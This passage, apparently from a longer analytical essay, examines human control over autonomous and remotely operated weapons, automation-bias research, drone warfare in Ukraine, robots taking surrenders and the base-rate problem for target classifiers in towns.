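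Refusal rates are especially useful because an army can measure them. Suppose software proposes 1,000 targets, 100 of them wrong, and reviewers refuse 10. Even if every refusal is correct, the reviewers have approved 90 wrong targets. An army rarely knows during a war how many proposed targets are wrong, but in an exercise it can slip known errors into the queue and count how many the reviewers catch.

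### Before launch and during flight

People can exercise control before launch, and Wood argues that this can be enough for a weapon that nobody can contact afterwards. A weapon that carries a single grenade cannot bring down a block of flats, and one that switches itself off after an hour will not attack the next morning. Wood also describes an anti-tank weapon that uses radar, sound and ground vibrations to tell tanks from cars, but cannot tell them from bulldozers or heavy farm machinery. A commander who knows this can keep it away from building sites and send it over farmland only at night, when farmers are unlikely to be out.

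Article 36 recognised this form of control in its 2013 paper. It noted that the legal case for using automatic guns on ships rests on the operator's understanding of the sensors and control over where and for how long they run. It criticised British policy for setting no standard for either.

Control before launch depends on how well the operator predicts what the weapon will encounter. The operator may not foresee, for example, that a farmer will harvest at night because rain is coming. If the drone has a working link, someone can still call off the attack, but only if they are watching and the picture is clear enough.

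Combining limits set in advance with live approval gives better protection than either alone. A commander might limit a drone to a small area around an enemy depot and have it look only for missile launchers. When it finds one, it sends an operator a picture and circles for 30 seconds, then flies home if nobody approves the attack. The commander controls the area and the type of target in advance, and the operator judges the actual object. If jamming blocks the picture, the launcher escapes. That may be an acceptable loss near a town, but in an empty desert a commander could reasonably decide it is not.

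Phrases such as "in the loop" don't specify which decisions a person makes. DiNapoli uses the example of a car with adaptive cruise control, which keeps its distance from the vehicle ahead. The driver is in the loop if the task is driving the car, but on the loop if the task is managing its speed. The same ambiguity arises when a pilot sends an unmanned aircraft to attack a target. Listing which decisions the pilot makes, and when, is more informative.

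### How many machines can one person control?

Even a well-informed operator can attend to only so many machines. Robotics researchers estimate the limit, called *fan-out*, with a simple formula:

*Machines per person = (time a machine can be left alone ÷ time each one needs) + 1*

If a robot can run for 60 seconds without help and then needs 20 seconds of attention, one operator can handle 60 ÷ 20 + 1 = 4 robots, because the operator has time to attend to three others while the first runs by itself. If each robot needs 60 seconds of judgement instead, the operator can handle 60 ÷ 60 + 1 = 2.

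Better self-driving lets a machine be left alone for longer, but it doesn't make a target easier to judge. A supply robot that drives for ten minutes and then needs 20 seconds of help has a fan-out of 31, meaning one operator could run 31 of them. If the same robot carries a gun, and the operator has to spend five minutes examining a possible target after each ten minutes of driving, the fan-out is 3.

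These figures are upper limits because they assume that machines need help one at a time and that the operator can switch between them instantly. If the operator takes 12 seconds to remember what each robot was doing, the original figure of 4 falls to about 2.9. In combat, machines also tend to need help at the same time. When four drones reach a village together and each needs a minute of the operator's judgement, the last one waits three minutes.

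One person may be able to direct a swarm's movements without being able to control its attacks. Ordering a hundred drones to search a valley takes an operator no longer than ordering one, so the formula doesn't seem to limit that task. But if ten of the drones each find a possible target, the operator has ten separate judgements to make, which take ten minutes at a minute each.

### Do people trust the machine too much?

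Time and information help only if the operator uses them. An operator with automation bias accepts the machine's output too readily, sometimes without looking at contrary evidence that is easy to find. Sometimes the operator sees that evidence and trusts the machine anyway, and more time alone won't fix that.

The best-known military case dates from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three people. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) attributes both incidents partly to failures in the Patriot's automatic tracking and identification of friendly aircraft. An error in an automated aid set off a series of human and machine failures, and established practice favoured the automated settings. This suggests that the army, as well as individual crews, relied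 too heavily on automation. Soldiers who follow standing procedure aren't necessarily biased, and training them to be more sceptical won't fix the procedure.

Horowitz and Kahn also ran an experiment with about 9,000 adults, roughly 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants used the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy. After five practice rounds, they did ten timed rounds, with 7 or 10 seconds for each partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds, they then received advice, which the researchers attributed to either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether the adviser had undergone extensive testing and training.

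Participants changed their answer in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from AI, the predicted rate was 20 percent for people with the least background in AI, 25 percent for those with some, and 16 percent for those with the most. A little familiarity seems to encourage reliance. But changing an answer isn't a mistake if the advice is right, so these figures measure reliance more than bias. The participants were also members of the public answering a survey, with no lives at stake.

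A follow-up study, *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), comes closer to measuring bias in soldiers. In May 2025, the researchers gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds with AI advice, where participants could check the answer themselves, cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9 percent of all trials and the comparison group in 9.0 percent, including trials in which the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, cadets followed it about 8 percent of the time and the comparison group about 18 percent, according to the researchers' model.

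The researchers suggest that military education may explain the difference, but other explanations are possible. The surveys took place three years apart, and the cadets were much better at the task. They got 77 percent of the practice rounds right, while the public got 52 percent, barely better than chance, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, but Horowitz himself told Defense One (2026) that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now".

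The study also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of trials, a doubtful figure that would make excessive distrust far more common than excessive trust. Each of the 236 cadets did five easy rounds, and 44 percent of rounds had an AI adviser. That makes about 519 trials, close to the 516 the researchers analysed, so they appear to have included rounds in which the advice agreed with the cadet's first answer. A cadet who answered correctly, received correct advice and kept the same answer may have been counted as rejecting the advice.

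Stronger evidence of distrust comes from *Black Box Warfare* (2026), a study in the Journal of Conflict Resolution that used a close replica of a real targeting system. According to the abstract, reproduced on the security expert Bruce Schneier's blog (Schneier (2026), in *AI for Military Support*), two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel found strong aversion to the algorithm's advice, especially when a strike threatened high collateral damage. Features that explained the advice reduced this aversion and led to more thoughtful evaluation. The result is hard to reconcile with the officers' accounts of Lavender. But study participants may be more careful than people with a long queue of targets, and an experiment can't easily reproduce months of pressure from superiors.

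The Australian Army Research Centre's *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield* reports simulations that suggest people may not always take a decision aid's data into account. Distrust of these aids can also lead to deaths, and Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin cite the crew of the Vincennes, who disregarded correct data from Aegis.

Improving the machine does not automatically solve the problem. The cadet study cites an earlier review which found that people over-relied more often on automation that was consistently very accurate than on automation whose accuracy varied. An operator who has seen 500 correct identifications in a row has little reason to expect the next one to be wrong. The Israeli experiments suggest that explanations can help, but Kahn and her co-authors warn that simplistic or mentally demanding ones can increase misplaced trust, particularly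 among people who know little about AI.

### Too vague, or too strict?

Holland Michel (2026), in *Outdated language obscures the risks of autonomous weapons*, argues that the phrase "meaningful human control" is too vague to be of practical use. Some people take it to mean a hand on the trigger, while others think it includes an engineer who wrote part of the targeting code years earlier. Holland Michel also considers the phrase too passive, since an army could satisfy it by installing a stop switch that nobody ever touches. The paper proposes "mindful" control, in which the user is attentive, undistracted and aware of their own biases.

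Attention is harder to inspect than a stop switch, so "mindful" may be no clearer than the word it replaces. If, as Holland Michel writes, "it is impossible to rush a mindful act", no officer can mindfully approve a shot in eight seconds. The more useful suggestion is an interface that accepts an approval only after the user has checked other sources for civilians, because an inspector can test for that.

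Wood objects that some versions of the standard are a "ban in disguise". If people must directly control each attack, they can't use weapons that operate without contact after launch, and many existing missile defences become unacceptable. The standard could even rule out a shell that releases several smaller warheads over an area, because the gunner cannot foresee exactly what each will hit.

Some supporters of the standard openly call for a ban. The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic's *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* states that only a prohibition on fully autonomous weapons can guarantee control over individual attacks. Article 36's original wording is more flexible than Wood suggests. Under it, one attack may include several target objects, but control stops being meaningful when a weapon carries out multiple attacks that each need their own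 timely consideration. A ship's gun firing at six missiles over open sea could pass that test, but a drone attacking six trucks in different villages could not, because each village calls for a separate judgement about civilians.

The term "meaningful human control" can be useful even though it is vague. The law of war already depends on vague words such as "excessive" and "feasible", and armies give them specific meaning through orders, training and investigations. States can do the same for "meaningful" by attaching checkable requirements to it. Without such requirements, a government can claim that any weapon meets the standard.

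### The rival phrases

The United States has repeatedly rejected "meaningful human control" and requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" instead. DiNapoli thinks American officials have sometimes read "control" too narrowly, as if it meant working the weapon by hand. The US directive does require that trained operators be able to understand an autonomous weapon, see its status, and switch it on and off. But "appropriate" is at least as vague as "meaningful", and judgment is a weaker requirement than control, because a commander can judge a situation well and still have no way to act on what happens an hour later.

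DiNapoli proposes that the Pentagon adopt meaningful human control, defined as a person's ability to understand and shape what a system does. This standard would also cover software that proposes targets, which the directive on autonomous weapons leaves out. DiNapoli does not require a means of intervening in every case, because many states already use defensive weapons without one. This exception is reasonable for a gun guarding a ship, but when a weapon is used over a town, the ability to intervene may be the only protection for someone who arrives after launch.

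Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons* describes control as a series of decisions by designers, commanders and operators. Designers choose the training data and screen layout, commanders set the area and permitted targets, and operators guide, watch and stop the weapon. In some ways the operator has the least control of the three. This explains well where mistakes begin, and it fits the Patriot incidents. Its weakness is that everyone can assume somebody else has made the important check. A designer may leave protecting civilians to the commander, who relies on the classifier, while the operator trusts both. The article calls on states to specify who exercises judgement, where and when. Without those details, "embedded human judgment" provides no minimum standard.

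In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) argue that "control" assumes simple machines and an operator who micromanages them. They prefer "meaningful human command", based on the *mission command* already practised in many Western armies, where a commander states the purpose, the acceptable risk and the desired result, and lets subordinates decide how to achieve it. This makes sense for supply robots, since a commander can tell them to get water to a position before dawn and leave the route to the software.

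Choosing whom to attack is different, because mission command depends on trust and shared understanding. A lieutenant who finds a school where the map shows a barracks knows that the order no longer makes sense, and can be punished for carrying it out anyway. A machine will react only if someone has given it the means to recognise a school and a rule for what to do next. Hepworth and colleagues acknowledge part of this difficulty when they answer "yes and no" to whether machines can meet several of the principles of mission command.

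The experts negotiating in Geneva now use the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Wood suspects that some states had come to see the older wording as too political. The new phrase combines the American preference for "judgement" with the campaigners' demand for "control", and "context-appropriate" allows the requirement to vary with the setting. That flexibility makes sense, but it also gives the army that wants to use the weapon a strong say in what the context requires.

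## How does delegation change the character of combat?

Questions about human control concern individual attacks. When both armies send thousands of machines to the front, the fighting as a whole also changes, even if a person still approves every shot. The best evidence of this comes from Ukraine, but most of the machines there are remotely operated, so the war shows the effects of distance and low cost much more clearly than those of autonomy.

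### Nature and character

Strategists who follow Carl von Clausewitz, a Prussian general of the Napoleonic era, separate the *nature* of war from its *character*. Hoffman gives the usual version of this distinction in *Will War's Nature Change in the Seventh Military Revolution?* (Winter 2017–18). War is by nature a violent contest of wills that serves political ends. Its character is the way people fight it, which changes with technology, law and culture. Railways changed the character of war, but a government that sent its troops by train to seize a province was still using violence for a political purpose.

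Clausewitz saw three forces in every war: passion, chance and political reason. Hoffman asks how autonomy would affect each. People whose country fights with robots may feel less involved in the war. Chance would remain, because software has its own kinds of failure and enemies will try to confuse it. Political direction is the most vulnerable, because leaders who have no time to decide on a response must delegate it in advance. Hoffman concludes that autonomy will gradually change the nature of war, but that violence, chance and human factors will persist.

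Alloui-Cros (2022), in *Does Artificial Intelligence Change the Nature of War?*, thinks AI changes only the character of war, not its nature, because land mines already operated without human intervention and no computer can calculate a people's will to resist. Jim Mattis, then US Defense Secretary, had long taught that war's nature is fixed but was now questioning that, according to AFP's *Artificial intelligence poses questions for nature of war* (2018). He told reporters that in a fully automatic war "we are all spectators", and that such a war would no longer serve a political purpose.

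Much of this dispute is about definitions. No machine has yet started a war or chosen a war's aims, so by the usual definition the nature of war has not changed. Hoffman's definition, which allows that nature to change by degrees, is more useful because it raises the practical question of how much political leaders still control events once the machines are fighting.

### A zone where anything that moves is hit

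The clearest change in the character of combat is what soldiers call the kill zone, a strip of land on both sides of the Ukrainian front. A reconnaissance drone watches a road there, its crew reports a vehicle, and pilots send small attack drones at the vehicle until one reaches it. The drones' range sets the width of the zone. A drone officer quoted in Euromaidan Press' *Storm a treeline?* puts it at 3 to 5 kilometres in 2023–24. By May 2026 it reached 15 to 25 kilometres from the front line, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Ukraine's Intermediate-Range Strike Campaign and New Mechanized Attacks* (2026). A Ukrainian corps commander, in Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's eastern kill zone is 25 km deep*, expects it to reach 30 kilometres by the end of the year. At 20 kilometres on each side of a 1,200-kilometre front, the zone covers 48,000 square kilometres, an area larger than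 the Netherlands.

Crossing 20 kilometres of this ground exposes a truck driving at 40 kilometres an hour for half an hour and a soldier walking at 4 kilometres an hour for five hours. In practice, the crossing takes far longer because people have to hide. Re: Russia, an analysis site, relays a report from a Russian military channel that troops in some sectors need up to three days to cover the last 15 to 17 kilometres.

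Armies have therefore stopped gathering in large groups near the front. The Institute for the Study of War, an American research group that favours more aid to Ukraine, writes that neither side can mass infantry or heavy equipment within 30 kilometres of the line. Russia mostly attacks with one to three soldiers at a time, who slip past Ukrainian strongpoints and try to gather behind them. This leaves the two sides' positions intermingled, with no continuous front line. Tanks are also used differently. In Reuters' *Drones dominate Ukraine battlefield four years into fighting* (2026), a Ukrainian tank commander describes keeping his T-72 under netting and using it as a stationary gun. The same report cites a French study that found drones caused less than 10 percent of casualties in 2022 and up to 80 percent in 2025.

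Having fewer soldiers in the zone doesn't make it safer for those who remain. The chief doctor of a military hospital in Kharkiv told Reuters that evacuation now takes more than three days on average. Military medicine used to aim for treatment within an hour. One patient arrived after wearing a tourniquet for over two months.

The zone depends on a balance between drones and countermeasures, and that balance can shift. In March 2026 Ukrainian armoured vehicles got 19 kilometres behind previously observed Russian positions in one sector. The Institute for the Study of War credits better planning, strikes on air defences and supply routes, and temporary local control of the air by Ukrainian drones. It calls these gains limited and says neither army can yet manoeuvre on a large scale. In October, *Drones buzz overhead, troops hunker underground in Ukraine's hellish kill zone* (Myre, 2026) still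 described a front that had barely moved in four years. Rob Lee, a military analyst, told Reuters it was too soon to write off the tank.

### Cheap weapons and quick decisions

Many attack drones cost a few hundred dollars. A Ukrainian soldier who shoots down drones told Reuters that he once saw 54 of them attack one target within an hour. At 500 dollars each, those drones would have cost 27,000 dollars, while a modern tank costs millions. At that price, an army can afford to miss 50 times, so its drones don't need to survive or always hit. But it still needs trained pilots, and it can run out of them before it runs out of drones.

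Decisions have become faster too. DELTA, the software in which Ukrainian units log their robot missions, also combines drone video and sensor reports into one live picture, and the Ministry of Defence made it mandatory for all units in August 2025. According to Bidochko, officers of the 3rd Army Corps say that ground robots let junior officers decide how to carry out a commander's intent. The shared live picture lets an officer coordinate units directly instead of waiting for approval through the hierarchy. Much of the extra speed therefore comes from people lower in the hierarchy making decisions, which doesn't require delegating those decisions to machines.

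Although combat decisions are now made quickly, the war in Ukraine has moved slowly. Russia took 22 months to capture Pokrovsk. The Institute for the Study of War calculates that Russian forces gained an average of 9.76 square kilometres a day in the first four months of 2025 and 2.9 in the same months of 2026, excluding areas they had only infiltrated. When both sides can find and hit a moving vehicle within minutes, the side that can stay still has the advantage, and that is usually the defender.

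### Hunting the operators

Unmanned weapons need many people. Mattis called the unmanned aerial vehicle the most misnamed weapon in the American arsenal, because it takes more people to fly one than to fly a crewed aircraft. Technicians and programmers support the pilots, and factories replace losses.

Defense One's *In a Robot War, Kill the Humans*, a 2020 commentary, argued that the people who operate and support military robots would become the main targets. An army that loses a cheap robot is out some money and the time it took to build, but when an operator is killed, it has to recruit and train a new one. Killing technicians weakens every robot they maintain, and wrecking a factory does more damage than destroying a few machines in the field. The commentary also argued that a soldier's death shocks the public more when people had believed the soldier was safe.

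Events in Ukraine support the claim about operators. In 2025 Rubikon, an elite Russian drone unit, developed methods for cutting Ukrainian supply routes far behind the front. By that August, Ukraine had begun a campaign to kill Rubikon's operators, and the Institute for the Study of War judges that this had greatly reduced the unit's effectiveness by early 2026. The Institute also attributes the decline to Rubikon's rapid expansion, which probably lowered the quality of its recruits and training. The two causes are hard to separate because a unit that loses experts has to take in beginners. Russia has since tried to recruit university students for its drone forces.

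Military drone pilots are lawful targets even when they work far behind the front. A drone factory can also be a lawful target, but its workers are civilians, so an attack on it must pass the proportionality test. The more an army depends on civilian engineers and suppliers, the more often its enemy will have to apply that test.

### Gartzke's warning about civilians

Gartzke (2019) predicts in *Blood and robots* that robot wars will weaken the inhibition against attacking civilians. In the theory of war behind this prediction, two governments in a dispute would both be better off agreeing at once to the terms that a war would eventually produce. They fight because they disagree about who would win and how much each side would endure, and because both have reasons to bluff. Fighting settles the matter because it causes losses, and a government that keeps losing soldiers without giving in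 proves that it cares about the issue.

If robots do the fighting, a government that loses 500 of them has shown only that it can afford robots. It can order more and refuse to concede, so wars become more frequent but less decisive. An enemy that wants concessions must threaten something harder to replace. It may begin with factories, but a country can still refuse to concede after losing them. Gartzke argues that if there are no soldiers left on the battlefield to kill, civilians are the remaining targets.

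When only one side has robots, the weaker side has even more reason to strike elsewhere, because it cannot reach the people fighting it. Gartzke expects it to turn to the other country's leaders, supply lines, allies and eventually its population. Something similar happened in the Second World War. Britain and the United States had invested in bombers partly to avoid the slaughter of the trenches, but their crews could rarely hit precise targets, and both countries ended up bombing cities.

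Gartzke's argument is weakest in assuming that killing civilians makes a government give in. The 18 Americans whose deaths in Somalia in 1993 persuaded President Clinton to withdraw, an example Gartzke cites, were soldiers, and the United States had little at stake there. The attacks of September 2001 killed nearly 3,000 people, most of them civilians, and the United States responded with two decades of war. Gartzke also credits the atomic bombs with changing the minds of Japan's leaders, but historians still argue over how much the Soviet declaration of war in the same week contributed. Still, a government may attack civilians because it expects this to work, even if it is wrong.

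The war in Ukraine is not yet a proper test of how delegation changes combat, because both sides still have many soldiers on the battlefield. Western officials estimated that Russia suffered about 9,000 more casualties in January 2026 than it could replace that month, according to reporting cited by the Institute for the Study of War.

Russia attacks Ukrainian cities, increasingly with drones. Rannou (2026), in *Russian drones flew nearly half of Earth's circumference over Kyiv*, reports that the Ukrainian outlet Texty counted more than 630 drones over Kyiv between 1 August and 20 October, twice as many as in the same period of 2025. But Russia was already bombarding cities in 2022, when ground robots were rare, so it cannot have started because it had too few soldiers to shoot at. Rising drone production may be enough to explain the increase, and the count does not measure how many people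 were harmed.

The fighting has spread backwards from the front, as Gartzke expected. Ukrainian drones now hit supply trucks more than 100 kilometres behind the line, as well as freight trains and fuel tankers. These attacks aim mainly at supplies. An attacker has many operators and supply lines to hit before it has any military reason to target civilians. A better test of Gartzke's theory would be whether, as robots replace infantry, attacks on civilians rise by more than the growth in drone production can explain.

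### Are leaders readier to use force?

Governments lose public support when they take casualties. If leaders can risk machines instead of soldiers, they may use force over issues for which they would not have risked soldiers. Hoffman expects more wars over minor interests, and expects them to last longer because voters will have less reason to demand an end. Gartzke cites American drone operations in Pakistan and Yemen as early examples. *Remote Controlled Restraint* (Lin-Greenberg 2019) notes that many scholars and policymakers share this fear, and *Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg 2022) describes an emerging consensus among researchers that drones make conflicts more likely to start.

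Starting a confrontation and escalating it are separate decisions, however, and drones may affect them in opposite ways. A government that loses a drone has no dead crew to avenge. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American Global Hawk surveillance drone. President Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying that killing about 150 people would be out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. That December, a rocket attack in Iraq killed an American contractor, and within two days the United States bombed the militia it held responsible. In January 2020 it used a drone to kill the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani. Many other things had changed in those six months, but the events are consistent with drones making it easier both to show restraint after a loss and to carry out a risky killing.

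Robots could also restrain a government. Hoffman suggests that people who are used to robots doing the fighting may come to see sending soldiers as a failure of policy. Alloui-Cros considers whether better analysis could prevent wars by reducing miscalculation, but doubts that machines can ever free people from war. Gartzke's theory suggests that machines could instead make miscalculation more likely, because a government that sends only machines reveals little of its determination, and its enemy may misjudge it.

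The effect probably depends on the kind of government and the size of the war. Russia invaded Ukraine with a large army and has carried on through enormous losses, so fear of casualties evidently did not hold it back. For a government that does fear casualties, robots remove an obstacle to raids and air strikes. They do much less to reduce casualties in an invasion, because soldiers still have to clear buildings and hold positions.

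### What the public accepts

Voters can restrain a government only if they object to what it does. The broadest evidence on whether they object to military uses of AI comes from *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026). The polling company Ipsos surveyed 9,000 adult internet users for the study, 1,000 in each of nine countries, between late January and early March 2026. Respondents rated six military uses of AI from 1 ("not at all appropriate") to 7 ("completely appropriate"). Three were non-lethal: analysing satellite images, recommending evacuation routes and controlling drones that disrupt enemy communications. The others were identifying targets for air strikes, suggesting attack options during combat, and operating a defence system that destroys enemy units without human intervention.

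The table gives average scores for three of the uses. The last column, also scored from 1 to 7, shows agreement with the statement that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control.

| Country | Satellite analysis | Air-strike targets | Autonomous defence system | "Never without human control" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 5.40 | 5.38 | 5.06 | 5.71 |
| China | 5.50 | 5.41 | 4.98 | 5.49 |
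| Spain | 5.30 | 5.22 | 4.87 | 6.09 |
| Italy | 5.19 | 5.04 | 4.65 | 6.14 |
| France | 5.39 | 5.03 | 4.42 | 6.12 |
| United States | 5.22 | 4.85 | 4.31 | 6.05 |
| Finland | 5.04 | 4.93 | 4.22 | 6.12 |
| Germany | 5.33 | 4.92 | 4.15 | 6.17 |
| United Kingdom | 5.08 | 4.67 | 3.89 | 6.13 |

The autonomous system came last in every country, but its average rating fell below 4, the middle of the scale, only in the United Kingdom. People in all nine countries also agreed, most of them strongly, that machines should never make life-and-death decisions alone. The wording of the question may explain part of this contradiction. It described a *defence* system attacking *enemy units*, with no civilians in sight, and the researchers expect that principled objections would matter more if the weapon were offensive. Many people also had no opinion. In France, only 674 of the 1,000 respondents rated the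 autonomous system.

Jungherr and colleagues then examined which attitudes were associated with support for all six uses combined. Support rose by 0.45 points with each extra point on a scale of belief in AI's benefits to society, and by 0.17 with each extra point of hawkishness. Principled opposition to autonomous killing had almost no association with combined support (−0.01), but it was associated with lower support for the autonomous system when the researchers analysed that item separately. Oddly, people who saw more risks in AI were slightly more supportive (0.10). They may think that if a technology is dangerous, their country needs to have it, or some people may simply choose high numbers throughout a survey.

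The study measured what people find appropriate, not whether robots would make them more willing to go to war, and it left out Ukraine, Russia and Israel. Its results suggest that public opinion restrains governments in only a narrow range of uses. A government that announced an autonomous weapon for killing people would meet some resistance, but one that used software to propose targets for air strikes would meet little.

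### When machines react before people can

Voters and ministers cannot restrain an exchange of fire that ends before they hear about it. Suppose two hostile states guard a border with automated drones and guns, each programmed to fire at whatever fires on them. One system mistakes a flock of birds for an attack and fires a round that lands across the border. The other side's weapons locate the gun and fire back within two seconds, and the first side does the same. After a minute, the two sides have exchanged about 30 attacks. Both systems have followed their rules correctly since the first mistake. Nobody ordered the battle, and a minister first hears of it in a phone call five minutes later.

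Something similar has happened in stock markets. On 6 May 2010, automated trading helped push the Dow Jones index down nearly 1,000 points, most of it within minutes, before prices recovered. Exchanges now suspend trading when prices fall too fast, but no equivalent authority can halt fighting between two enemies.

An enemy could also cause such a clash on purpose. Alloui-Cros points out that an opponent who works out a machine's rules can predict its behaviour and exploit it. More flexible rules make the machine harder for both the enemy and its owners to predict. Hoffman adds that hackers could corrupt the data commanders rely on, and warns that war may escalate faster than in the past.

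These are arguments rather than findings, and no known war has started this way. Evidence from Ukraine can't settle the question, because both armies were already fighting when they automated, and the danger is greatest between states still at peace. Hoffman quotes an American general's prediction that military decisions will take microseconds, but this applies mainly to cyberattacks. A missile flying at 300 metres a second takes about five and a half minutes to cover 100 kilometres, so leaders often have some time before it lands, and usually much more before they have to strike back.

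Delay can prevent a disaster. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged the report a false alarm. A system programmed to respond would have acted on it.

States can keep most of the benefit of fast machines without this risk by automating interception and leaving retaliation to people. A ship's gun that destroys an incoming missile doesn't hit the launcher, so the other side's machines have no attack to respond to. Firing at the launcher is a separate decision that can nearly always wait for a person.

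## Why is contact with civilians and surrendering soldiers harder to delegate?

A soldier who throws down a rifle and surrenders stops being a lawful target within seconds, whereas a missile flying towards a ship remains one until it is destroyed. A civilian may never have been a lawful target, however suspicious they look from the air. Besides choosing targets, soldiers who meet people face to face shout instructions, listen to the answers, search pockets and bandage wounds. Remotely operated machines have taken over a small part of this work in Ukraine, where they have been used to capture prisoners.

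### Surrendering to a robot

In July 2025 Ukraine's 3rd Assault Brigade attacked a fortified Russian position in the Kharkiv region with FPV drones and ground robots carrying explosives. According to the brigade's account, quoted in Defense One's *Russians will surrender to robots. Russian robots won’t*, another robot was already approaching the wrecked dugout when the survivors announced their surrender. Trench Art's *An All-Robot Ukrainian Assault Team Terrorized Russian Troops Into Surrendering* reports that two men threw out a scrap of cardboard on which they had written that they wanted to surrender. An aerial drone then led them down the road to Ukrainian infantry, who took them prisoner.

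The robots provided the threat, while the operators noticed the cardboard, took its message as sincere, held back the next bomb and used a drone as a guide.

Other accounts of that month's events differ. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that a ground robot fired a rocket and broadcast a demand to surrender or die, and that 17 Russians came out. *'Robots don't bleed'* (Kottasová, Tarasova-Markina and Butenko) quotes the robot unit's commander, Mykola Zinkevych, as saying that the position fell "without a single shot being fired", which is hard to reconcile with the brigade's description of drone strikes. Defense One identifies this skirmish, rather than the later Khartiia assault, as the "first" that Zelenskyy announced in April 2026.

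The best-known footage, from January 2026, shows three Russian soldiers near Lyman walking with raised arms towards a robot carrying a machine gun, then lying down. Lowy Institute's *Ukraine ground robots are increasingly going offensive* calls this probably the first recorded surrender to a remotely piloted ground vehicle, although the July case is earlier if the brigade's account is right. DevDroid, which made the robot, had never expected its machines to take captives. Its research director, Oleg Fedoryshyn, says in *A Ukrainian arms maker was surprised to see Russian soldiers surrender* (2026) that Ukrainian soldiers were probably nearby, since army units don't tell the company everything.

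In a third case, near Huliaipole, the Russians didn't know they were facing a robot. They heard a machine gun and gave up, and the soldiers behind the robot took them prisoner, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russians surrendered to Ukrainian robot without knowing it was robot* (2026). A platoon commander from the same battalion described what may be the same event in more detail in 24 Канал's *Кричали так, что было слышно далеко* (2026). Scouts were searching a settlement when Russian soldiers fatally wounded one of them. The scouts pulled back, and drones and the robot fired for five to seven minutes. The Russians then shouted that they wanted to surrender, and a reconnaissance group was close enough to communicate with them. The Ukrainians captured four or five men.

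UNITED24 Media's *Ukrainian drone units forced over 100 Russian soldiers to surrender this winter* gives the total for the winter of 2025–26. In October 2026 Ukraine claimed to have taken more than 250 prisoners in an operation that used armed robots dropped behind Russian lines. Video of the operation shows Ukrainian soldiers guarding a column of prisoners, but Kottasová and Vlasova (2026) could not verify it in *Ukraine says it forced 250 Russian soldiers to surrender in daring operation*. Some prisoners describe eating bark and grass, so hunger may have contributed as much to the surrenders as the robots did.

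These cases come from the side that took the prisoners, and an army has little reason to publish footage of a surrender that went wrong. Ukrainian units also want captives to exchange for their own people, so they have a practical as well as a legal reason to hold fire. Still, sending a machine protects soldiers. Fedoryshyn points out that a prisoner who sets off a hidden grenade beside a robot will only "destroy some metal".

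### What an autonomous weapon would have to recognise

In all these cases, people watched the Russians and decided when to stop shooting. An autonomous weapon would have to stop by itself. The duty to spare anyone *hors de combat* covers a soldier who "has clearly expressed an intention to surrender" (Article 36, *Targeting people*, 2019), as long as the soldier commits no hostile act and doesn't try to escape.

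No treaty lists the signs that count as surrender. The ICRC notes that states disagree even about the white flag, which France and Belgium treat as a surrender but the United States and Canada treat as a request to talk. A soldier who lowers a rifle to raise both hands may look to a sensor much like one about to lift it and fire. Wounded soldiers may lie still, wave their arms in pain or crawl towards the enemy for help.

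Modern software could have read the handwriting on the cardboard in the Kharkiv region, but a machine would also have had to treat a piece of rubbish landing outside a dugout as worth reading, connect it with the men inside, and have a rule for stopping the robot already on its way. The operators did this even though no one had foreseen the situation. A machine must also allow for deception, because some soldiers illegally pretend to surrender and then attack.

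Recognising the gesture is also only the first step. DCAF's *The legal and practical elements of surrender in international humanitarian law* divides surrender into an attempt, a stage in which the other side processes it, and completion. If a weapon only stops firing, the person is still armed, and another weapon may attack them.

A force that ignores all surrenders can also break the rule against fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors. The ICRC warns that autonomous weapons used in large numbers against people could have this effect if they cannot recognise who is out of the fight. The published accounts of the test near Bakhmut give no indication that its drones could have spared a surrendering soldier.

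Armies lawfully use artillery shells, which can't recognise a surrender either. Sparrow (2015), in *Twenty Seconds to Comply*, explains that this inability does not rule out using a weapon if the target has only a short time between launch and impact in which to surrender. That reasoning does not extend to a weapon that hunts for hours. The only surrendering soldiers that a shell with a 30-second flight time can hit are those who gave up during those 30 seconds, while a drone that searches a battlefield for six hours may find soldiers who gave up five hours after its launch.

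### The same software in a trench and in a town

Surrendering soldiers were fighters a moment ago, but most people in a town never were, which makes even a good classifier dangerous there. Suppose, for illustration, that software examines everyone in an area and flags the people it classifies as fighters. It finds 95 percent of the fighters and wrongly flags 2 percent of the civilians.

| | Front line | Town |
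|---|---|---|
| People in the area | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Fighters | 900 | 50 |
| Civilians | 100 | 9,950 |
| Fighters flagged | 855 | 47.5 |
| Civilians flagged | 2 | 199 |
| Civilians among those flagged | 0.2% | 81% |

The software is equally accurate at the front and in the town. In the town, though, four out of five people it flags are civilians, because there are so many civilians and so few fighters that the 2 percent of civilians it wrongly flags far outnumber the 95 percent of fighters it correctly flags. An army that tested the software at the front, where 99.8 percent of the people it flagged were fighters, would have learned almost nothing about how it would perform in the town.

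To bring the share of civilians among the people flagged in the town down to 1 percent, engineers would have to cut the rate of false flags from 1 in 50 to about 1 in 21,000. By a common rule of thumb, if a test of *n* cases produces no errors, we can be 95 percent confident that the error rate is no higher than 3 ÷ *n*. To show that the system met the target, engineers would therefore have to test it on about 62,000 civilians in realistic conditions without a single false flag.

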